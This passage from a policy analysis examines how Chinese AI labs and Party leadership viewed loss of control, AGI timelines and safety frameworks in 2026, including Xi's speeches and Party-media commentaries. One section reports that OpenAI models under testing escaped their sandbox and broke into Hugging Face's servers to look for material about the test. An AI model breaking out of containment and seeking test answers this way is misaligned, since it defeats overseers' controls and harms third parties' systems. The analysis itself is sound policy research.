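The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, sums up his approach as the "AI-45° Law", which says that capability and safety should advance together, along a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. The law expresses a priority but can't be used to measure progress, because the angle depends on the units. If a model's score on a coding test doubles while its rate of dangerous behaviour falls from 2% to 1%, nobody can say whether safety has kept up. Logogram is also unimpressed by the laboratory's "SafeWork" model, which Zhou presents as safe by design, because its training doesn't obviously differ from standard methods. But Logogram considers the laboratory's safety research among the best and most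 extensive in China.

The comparison doesn't show that concern comes from a public mandate rather than from belief in AGI, because Zhou also believes in AGI and says he has been thinking about it since 2016. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is also state-backed, and its chairman, Huang Tiejun, expects AGI. Huang co-wrote a paper on the security risks of AGI in 2021 and signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. He has called for investment in dealing with the risks to match the passion for development. But BAAI has not produced much safety research, according to Logogram.

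BAAI has state backing and a chairman who expects AGI and worries about it, yet it does little safety work. Zhou's decision to make safety one of the laboratory's main jobs, and to give people the resources to do it, better explains Shanghai's record. State funding made that easier, since a laboratory with public money can publish a framework without losing customers. It also gave the work an audience, because state bodies have begun to ask for the same kind of test. One state tester has added loss of control to its benchmark, according to *AI Safety in China #26*.

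Very few people have to follow the laboratory's red lines. Paul Triolo, who attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand to see Alibaba's or DeepSeek's models before release, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve them. The laboratory also develops models that compete with those it might evaluate.

### Why the companies publish so little

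The best-supported explanation is that companies regard safety as the regulator's job. Alvin Wang Graylin spoke to people from the leading laboratories at the same conference. According to Asia Society's account, he reported that they generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority of their own. Loss of control was "largely absent" from their priorities, and they already found the rules burdensome.

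When a rule does exist, companies act quickly. In the summer of 2026 Alibaba took the agent features of its Qwen app offline because of new regulations on human-like AI services, and ByteDance did the same with Doubao about a week later, according to Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026). These were popular products in a crowded market, so the companies can evidently take precautions that hurt their business. Officials have not demanded similar precautions against loss of control. They allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 with open weights, and Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* concludes that they did not consider the releases an unacceptable risk.

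ByteDance's new department for "AI data and safety" seems to reflect this attitude too. It ranks equally with the company's main AI research group, and its head, Wang Yinglei, used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes its work as finding, generating, cleaning and checking training data. Good data can make a model safer, but the work described doesn't include keeping a capable system under control.

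Another explanation is that founders don't expect superintelligence soon, or at all. This fits Liang, who foresees a gradual "singularity", and the wider mood among Chinese specialists. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. The explanation does not fit Wu, who has publicly predicted superintelligence and whose company still has no published framework.

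Chinese companies may also feel safer because they are behind. A company six months behind can watch what happens to the leader's models and expect to hear about any disaster before its own models could cause one. No founder has publicly given this as a reason, so the evidence for it is circumstantial. Relying on this for safety would be risky, because the leader might not report its accidents, and the follower might copy a model's abilities without copying the monitoring around it. The warning time is also short. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in the first half of 2026 because of its hacking abilities, and by August Zhipu had a model nearly as good as the American ones and was preparing to release its weights for free.

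Several laboratory staff told Graylin that American chip controls make AI less safe, because companies with little compute are more likely to cut corners on testing. They said that if the United States were serious about safety, it would let them have more chips. This argument suits their interests, and it is weak for testing, which takes little compute compared with training. If a company ran 10,000 safety tests of 100,000 tokens each on a model with 40 billion active parameters, at two operations per parameter for each token, the tests would take 8 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is less than a thousandth of 1% of the 10²⁵ needed to train such a model. Even a thousand times as much testing would take less than 1% of the compute used for training.

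The argument is better for research. To find out whether a new training method makes models more honest, a company has to train several models, which takes computing power it could use to improve its products. Skilled people are scarce too, and Liang had half of his core researchers labelling data in May 2026. But Zhipu's research budget is big enough to pay for a much larger Safety Center.

The last possibility is that people have doubts and keep them to themselves. DeepSeek's unpublished evaluations are some evidence for this. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* also reports that Chinese technology outlets cover Western arguments about AGI and control, and that employees of the leading companies may well read them, so ignorance is an unlikely reason for the silence. But the arguments may not have persuaded them. The researchers Afra Wang met in the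 spring of 2026 did not seem to feel responsible for humanity's fate.

### Whether a published policy is the right test

Some analysts think these comparisons judge China by Western-style paperwork. Triolo argues that foreigners spent two years asking where China's AI safety institute was, while China was building a network of laboratories, standards bodies and evaluators that share that work. The host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, who spent two weeks there, disputes the common American claim that China doesn't care about AI safety, and compares the two countries' regulations and research institutions as well as their companies' safeguards.

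They are right that a published policy is a poor measure of sincerity. American companies publish theirs partly because laws in California and New York require large developers to have safety frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute links the latest round of updates to approaching American and European deadlines. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. xAI has a published framework, but the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. The difference between xAI and DeepSeek may therefore partly reflect California law, not just how much each founder worries.

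The index also can't distinguish a company that tests in secret from one that doesn't test, so DeepSeek would get much the same grade either way. Its F is good evidence that outsiders can't check on it, but only weak evidence about what its staff believe.

But the Chinese alternative has a gap where AGI would matter most, in companies' internal use of AI. Chinese rules mainly apply to services offered to the public, and so do most outside evaluations. A model that helps to train its successor can go wrong inside the company months before anyone submits it for approval. Only the company can watch for that, so it matters whether Zhipu and DeepSeek have rules for their own use of AI as well as their customers' use. They could show that they do by publishing a framework or by letting an outside body, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, inspect their systems in confidence. Several people at the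 July conference told Graylin, unprompted, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites.

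## How expected timelines affect the leadership's concern about catastrophe

Chinese AI companies mostly leave extreme risks to the government, so it matters how seriously the government takes them. One common view is that leaders will worry about superintelligence if they expect it soon and focus on other things if they don't. Xi and several Party outlets spoke about loss of control in 2026, so that view can be tested against what they said and what they did next.

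### The argument from timelines

A state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control over AI a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger was unlikely in the near term.

An example with invented numbers shows how much expected timelines can matter. Two officials on a budget committee, Wei and Qiao, agree that superintelligence would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if anyone built it, but they disagree about when it might arrive. The committee can fund an AI safety programme that would cut that chance to 8%.

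| | Wei | Qiao |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of superintelligence within ten years | 50% | 2% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it arrives | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe within ten years | 5% | 0.2% |
| Reduction from the safety programme | 1 point | 0.04 points |

Suppose spending the same money on pandemic preparation would lower the chance of an equally bad disaster by 0.2 percentage points. Wei should then vote for AI safety and Qiao for pandemic preparation, even though they agree on how dangerous superintelligence is. A short timeline might also make Wei think superintelligence is more dangerous, because researchers would have less time to learn how to control it. If Wei raised the estimate of that danger from 10% to 20%, the estimated chance of catastrophe within ten years would double to 10%.

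Some real estimates are as high as Wei's. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

The argument's weak point is its ten-year window. Qiao might expect superintelligence in 2056. If learning to control it takes ten years, China can wait until 2046 to start, but if it takes thirty, China has to start now. A long timeline justifies waiting only for someone who also thinks the problem can be solved fairly quickly.

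Zeng Yi, a brain-inspired AI researcher who also heads a safety institute in Beijing, is very worried about AI but hasn't committed himself to a short timeline, and his concern doesn't depend on one. He told the UN Security Council in 2023, in a briefing quoted by MIRI, that the risk of AI causing human extinction exists in both the short and the long term. He added that people had not given superintelligence any practical reason to protect humankind, "which may take decades to achieve". He could have meant that superintelligence may take decades, or that finding such a reason may. On 4 July 2026 he told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that the extinction risk "has always existed" (一直存在), according to the news site Guancha (2026).

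### Other sources of concern, and the case for racing

Officials can also worry about control because of past incidents. If Qiao learns that an AI agent has broken into another company's servers, he has a reason to support rules on agents even if he still gives superintelligence only a 2% chance.

General caution can have the same effect even without an incident. In July 2023, less than three months after the Politburo first mentioned general AI, China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, called for regulation to stop AI becoming a "runaway wild horse", and for people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Chinese policymakers have also long asked for AI to be "controllable" (可控). Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, writing in DigiChina's forum on Xi's July speech, points out that the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. So an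 official can call for controllable AI while thinking only of today's chatbots.

A different objection is that people who expect AGI soon may race to build it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that racing would raise the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 15% if superintelligence arrives, and raise China's chance of getting there first from 20% to 50%. Let a catastrophe cost 100 units and coming second cost *L*. The expected costs are then roughly

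*caution: 10 + 0.8L*

*racing: 15 + 0.5L*

Racing has the lower expected loss when *L*, the loss from coming second, is above about 17. If Wei thinks that loss would be 10, Wei should be cautious, and if Wei thinks it would be 40, Wei should race. A shorter timeline makes the decision more important but doesn't change which option is better, because the chance of superintelligence (50% here) multiplies both expected losses equally.

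Many Chinese technologists think China could copy a leader's methods quickly, which implies a low *L*. If officials share that view, a shorter timeline should make them more cautious. But *L* would rise sharply in an intelligence explosion, so the case for racing is strongest in the scenario where loss of control is most worrying.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Smith recounts that within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman quickly agreed. Amodei said he had become more worried because of the attack on Hugging Face and the prospect that AI would soon improve itself without human help. So even in the United States, where people constantly talk about timelines, a short timeline alone was not enough to prompt a call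 to slow down.

### January: superintelligence in the *People's Daily*

On 9 January 2026 the Party newspaper ran its dialogue between the commentator Peng Fei and Zeng Yi, *为何全球关注超级人工智能*. Peng began by saying that people were full of enthusiasm (充满热情) when they talked about general AI, then contrasted this with superintelligence. That distinction allows the Party to encourage general AI, as the Five-Year Plan did two months later, while being wary of superintelligence.

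The editors must have known Zeng's views when they invited him. He had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and in a 2024 interview he said that a superintelligence would see humans "as humans see ants". By giving him space, the newspaper treated catastrophic risk from superintelligence as a respectable subject for its readers, many of whom are officials. But a conversation with an outside scientist doesn't commit the leadership to anything, and given Zeng's "decades" remark, inviting him doesn't suggest that the editors expected superintelligence soon.

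### July: Xi at the World AI Conference

Xi's speech in Shanghai on 17 July carries far more authority. He said AI was advancing "at a staggering speed" and called for measures "to forestall loss of control", in the translation MIRI uses. He also asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI would always stay under human control. According to Arcesati, this was his first known mention of loss of control (失控) as a risk specific to AI. He had raised it at a Politburo study session in January, but as a risk of future technologies in general.

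Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noticed that Xi gave safety a prominent place this time. Leaders used to mention it at the end of their remarks on AI, or in a brief list of governance topics. Xi had also spent longer than usual on it at a national science conference a few days earlier.

In the same forum, Lu gives two explanations for the change. The first is that decision makers saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged, but those models are now close to the frontier. This is a version of the argument from timelines, since the danger has moved nearer. The second is diplomatic. A country that wants to lead global AI governance has to show that it shares other countries' concerns, which it can do without expecting AGI. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

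Xi also asked for attention to AI's "inherent and secondary" risks (内生和衍生风险), which ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* translates as "endogenous and derivative". Arcesati thought the distinction might reflect worry about flaws in the design of models, including unpredictable behaviour. An article published in the *People's Daily* on 1 December makes this less likely. In *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* ("Speed up building a safe and controllable system of AI development"), Zhang Hongshi (2026), who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, gives false output, misuse of data and deepfakes as examples of inherent and application risks. He lists loss of control, along with malicious misuse, as a cause of secondary risks to public safety and ethics. A provincial academic is a weak authority on what Xi meant, but his article suggests that officials may take "inherent risk" to mean problems such as false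 output.

Two days after the speech, a commentary on the *Qiushi* website explained another of Xi's phrases, that AI should be a fine horse that runs both fast and steadily. On steadiness, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* ("Let AI, this fine horse, run both fast and steadily") (*Qiushi* website commentator, 2026) warned about biased algorithms, filter bubbles, invasion of privacy and a widening gap between rich and poor countries. These are problems with ordinary software, so someone can worry about them without expecting AGI.

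According to the same commentary, over five years China will offer developing countries 5,000 AI training places and help bring a weather-warning system, Mazu, into use in 30 countries. The commentator also asks for risk assessment and emergency procedures, but gives no figures for those.

### July and August: the break-in at Hugging Face

On 24 July the *Qiushi* website published a very different commentary, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI goes out of control?"), by Zhong Yan (2026). Zhong was responding to OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released had broken into Hugging Face.

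OpenAI had been testing how well the models could find and exploit security flaws. The researchers relaxed the safety restrictions to see the models' full ability, but gave the models no direct internet access. In Zhong's account, the models used a flaw to get out of the test environment and onto the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test and got into its servers. Zhong compares them to a student who climbs out of an exam hall and searches the teacher's office for the answers.

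Zhong argues that checking each of a model's outputs doesn't make its whole course of action safe. An agent with a narrow goal and enough tools can, without any malice, take hundreds or thousands of small steps that add up to something its designers never imagined. This explanation applies to existing models, so Zhong can be alarmed by the break-in without taking any view on superintelligence.

The date Zhong mentions comes from Musk, who predicted that AI could surpass human intelligence by 2030. Zhong also cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI escapes control entirely, and the opposing view of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong concludes that more and more people consider loss of control a real risk rather than science fiction.

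Zhong's recommendations are modest for someone who believed those numbers. He wants leading companies to add guardrails, along with clear limits on what agents may decide, records of what they do and warnings when they create risks. He rules out refusing to develop AI. An official who halved Hinton's estimate because he doubted Musk's date would still face a 5% to 10% chance of losing control within a few years, and would probably want more than records and warnings. Zhong seems to report the forecasts as opinions worth knowing about, without planning around them.

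The two July commentaries are useful evidence because the same website published them five days apart, after the same speech. The first describes safe AI as treating people fairly and protecting their data, while the second discusses machines that escape. No official had announced a new timeline in between, but OpenAI had disclosed the break-in. The comparison is imperfect because the second author set out to write about the incident, but it still favours the view that incidents can produce concern by themselves.

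A *People's Daily* commentary of 6 August, Meng Fanzhe's *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* (2026) ("Riding the fine horse of AI well"), treats the break-in in much the same way. Meng says governance had not kept up with the technology, and mentions that officials had commissioned a mandatory national standard for AI agent security. He also notes, in China's favour, that several closed models refused to help analyse the attack because of their safety rules, so Hugging Face's engineers used a Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, on their own machines. He concludes that openness improves safety. The incident gave Chinese commentators reason both to worry about AI and to promote Chinese AI, which makes it harder to tell how worried they were.

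### September: a cool response to American alarm

The Chinese government did not echo the fear of extinction that spread through the American press after Coxon's resignation. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published his essay on AI's six principal risks on 13 September, and China rejected American calls to slow down, as Rao reported. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) notes that Chen doesn't mention human extinction. His first concern is that deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" could damage social stability, and his second is cyber attacks that make it easier to collect sensitive information.

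Chen runs the state security ministry, so his priorities are understandable. But he published the essay at the height of the American alarm, two months after Xi's speech and the break-in. If the leadership now saw superintelligence as an imminent threat to the state, the essay would have been an obvious place to mention it.

Puel (2026) argues in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. This could eventually lead the leadership to worry about superintelligence for political reasons, because the Party couldn't control a machine that no human can control.

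On 21 September, the *Beijing Youth Daily* printed a more dismissive response, *最该被恐惧的，是手握“致命武器”的人* ("The people to fear most are those holding the 'deadly weapon'") by Yu Yongjie (2026). Yu accepts that some models have broken out of their tests, but blames the companies that chose to build them. He says people in the West worry more about AI than people in the East because Chinese people trust their state to correct any force that harms society. He also observes that no technology has yet caused doomsday.

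Yu's first point assumes that the state would notice the problem in time and still be able to correct it, which it couldn't do if it had lost control of the AI. His second proves little, since nobody would be left to write a column if a technology had wiped out humanity. Still, his column shows how officials could expect AGI soon and remain calm if they trust the state to handle any technology.

Chinese regulators took loss of control more seriously than Yu did. In the same month, China published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists loss of control among AI's risks, according to Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect. He said this in 澎湃新闻's interview *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026) ("Miailhe: if AI has a 20% chance of destroying humanity, what should we do?"). A state youth newspaper's website republished the interview under that headline, so the subject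 was evidently not taboo.

### November: an intelligence explosion in *Qiushi*

On 16 November, *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

智能爆发 is unlikely to have its looser meaning here, an "intelligence burst" that could describe the current boom in AI products, because a boom in products doesn't ordinarily threaten human survival. The November warning concerns the goals a far more capable system might have, whereas the July commentaries were about what an agent might do with too much access. The November warning is therefore the best evidence among the Party-media warnings of 2026 that someone with influence takes superintelligence seriously.

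It also differs from Yang Jianlei's argument, published in June in the Party journal *Hongqi Wengao*, that panic about machines replacing humans was a misunderstanding that could lead to strategic misjudgement. Both journals publish authors who disagree with each other, so the difference may reflect the two writers' views rather than a change in official thinking.

The article may still express only the journal's own view, as jacquesthibs acknowledges. *Qiushi* publishes Xi's speeches, but also articles by officials well below the top, such as Yu Xiaohui's in May. Publication there means that senior editors found the warning acceptable, but the Politburo doesn't necessarily agree with it.

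The article also doesn't call for slowing down. Wei might write such an article and still oppose a slowdown, for fear that the Americans would carry on. Qiao might write it too, since a warning about what would happen in an intelligence explosion doesn't imply that one is coming soon. Someone with Yu Yongjie's confidence in the state could also write it and think that good governance would be enough. The warning is therefore good evidence of concern, but only weak evidence about how soon an intelligence explosion is expected.

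The *Qiushi* article on shared dangers may instead have been meant to prepare readers for an agreement, since Xi was due to meet Donald Trump three days after it came out. But *Qiushi* comes out on the 1st and 16th of every month, so the timing may be a coincidence.

### The meeting in Shenzhen

Xi and Trump met on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Trump said the next day that they "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. According to jacquesthibs, China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

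Most of what is public comes from the American side, and Trump was describing something the two governments had not yet done. Xi had already agreed with Joe Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Bessent's version goes further if it covers all military decisions, but it doesn't depend on any belief about AGI, since a general who considers today's models unreliable already has enough reason to keep people in charge of weapons.

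The joint guardrails could be more informative, depending on what they cover. The two governments could agree to stop criminals using AI for cyber attacks even if they expected only better versions of current models. But they would probably not agree to limit AI systems that train their successors unless both took an intelligence explosion seriously.

### What followed the statements

The table sets out what each statement indicated about timing and which rules or money followed it.

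| Statement | What it indicates about timing | Known rule or money by early December |
|---|---|---|
| *People's Daily* dialogue with Zeng Yi, 9 January | Zeng had mentioned "decades" in 2023 | None |
| Xi's speech, 17 July | "Staggering speed", no reported date | Governance framework 3.0 in September, no budget |
| Zhong's commentary, 24 July | Musk's 2030, as one opinion among several | National standard on agents, already commissioned by 6 August |
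| *Qiushi* article, 16 November | A warning about what could happen in an intelligence explosion | None |
| Xi–Trump meeting, 19 November | No reported date | Joint guardrails still to come |

The standard on agents was probably in preparation before the break-in, because Meng mentioned it just about two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Even so, it addresses the kind of risk that incidents reveal, since it covers what an agent can access and whether anyone can trace what it did.

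Early December is too soon to expect a regulation based on the *Qiushi* article. Zhang Hongshi's article of 1 December, which draws on Xi's July speech, gives some idea of what officials were considering by then. Zhang wants developers to connect safety requirements across every stage from research to a model's retirement, with close monitoring, audit records and human backup for high-risk systems. He also proposes emergency drills and a list of forbidden uses. He doesn't say when more dangerous systems might arrive, and he doesn't discuss superintelligence. Some of his measures would still help against it, especially if "research" includes models that a company uses only internally, which Chinese rules mostly don't cover.

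The lack of a rule is stronger evidence than the lack of a known budget, since regulators had acted quickly that summer on human-like AI services, while safety research can draw on general science funds. After Xi's speech, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China wrote that she expected more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what companies could publish. Mandatory tests for loss of control would burden the industry and would be much better evidence of concern than another commentary.

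According to ChinaTalk, Reuters reported on 7 July on possible restrictions on overseas access to advanced Chinese models. These would also be costly. Arcesati says it is unclear whether the idea comes from concern about the models' behaviour or from fear that foreigners will obtain Chinese know-how. Restricting only foreign users would be an odd response to worries about losing control of the models, because that could also happen when they are used in China.

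### The hopeful and the doubtful reading

MIRI compiled its memo on China in July 2026 to show that Chinese leaders want to coordinate on the dangers of AI. The memo includes Xi's speech, Premier Li Qiang's 2025 call for a global governance framework "as soon as possible", and China's signature on the 2023 Bletchley Declaration. It also mentions China's AI safety institute, whose leaders include Zeng and two other prominent scientists who have expressed concern about deadly superhuman AI.

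The official statements are consistent, but they mostly show a wish for international rules. The explicit talk of extinction in the memo comes from scientists, not from Xi or Li. MIRI dates China's willingness to cooperate to at least 2017, long before most people had short timelines. If that is right, much of this willingness must have another cause, such as general caution or the wish for a larger role in writing the rules.

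Noah Smith, an economics writer, took a gloomier view on 14 September, the day after Chen's essay. He wrote in the subtitle of his article that "we need to make CHINA properly scared", which implies that it wasn't yet. Chen's list of risks and Beijing's rejection of a slowdown both support his view. The *Qiushi* warning two months later is evidence against it, though the warning didn't include a call to slow down.

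The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because a government would need to be more worried about catastrophe to accept some agreements than others. Beijing can support human control of weapons, or rules for AI agents, out of ordinary caution. Halting work on self-improving AI would mean giving up economic growth and perhaps military power, so a government would agree to it only if it believed both that the danger was close and that the other side would stop too.

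Thompson says Americans often reason that the United States can't slow down unless China does, and that since China won't, the United States can't. The statements of 2026 support the premise that China won't slow down on its own, but they don't establish that it would refuse the joint slowdown MIRI hopes for. If Chinese officials reason the same way about the United States, each country can justify not slowing down by pointing to the other.

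Miailhe suggests starting with measures that don't require agreement about timelines. He told 澎湃新闻 in October that the two countries should set common limits on loss of control and malicious use, beginning with ways to detect, report and respond to incidents. Wei and Qiao could both support that. Miailhe named the Shenzhen summit and another in Florida at the end of the year as opportunities.
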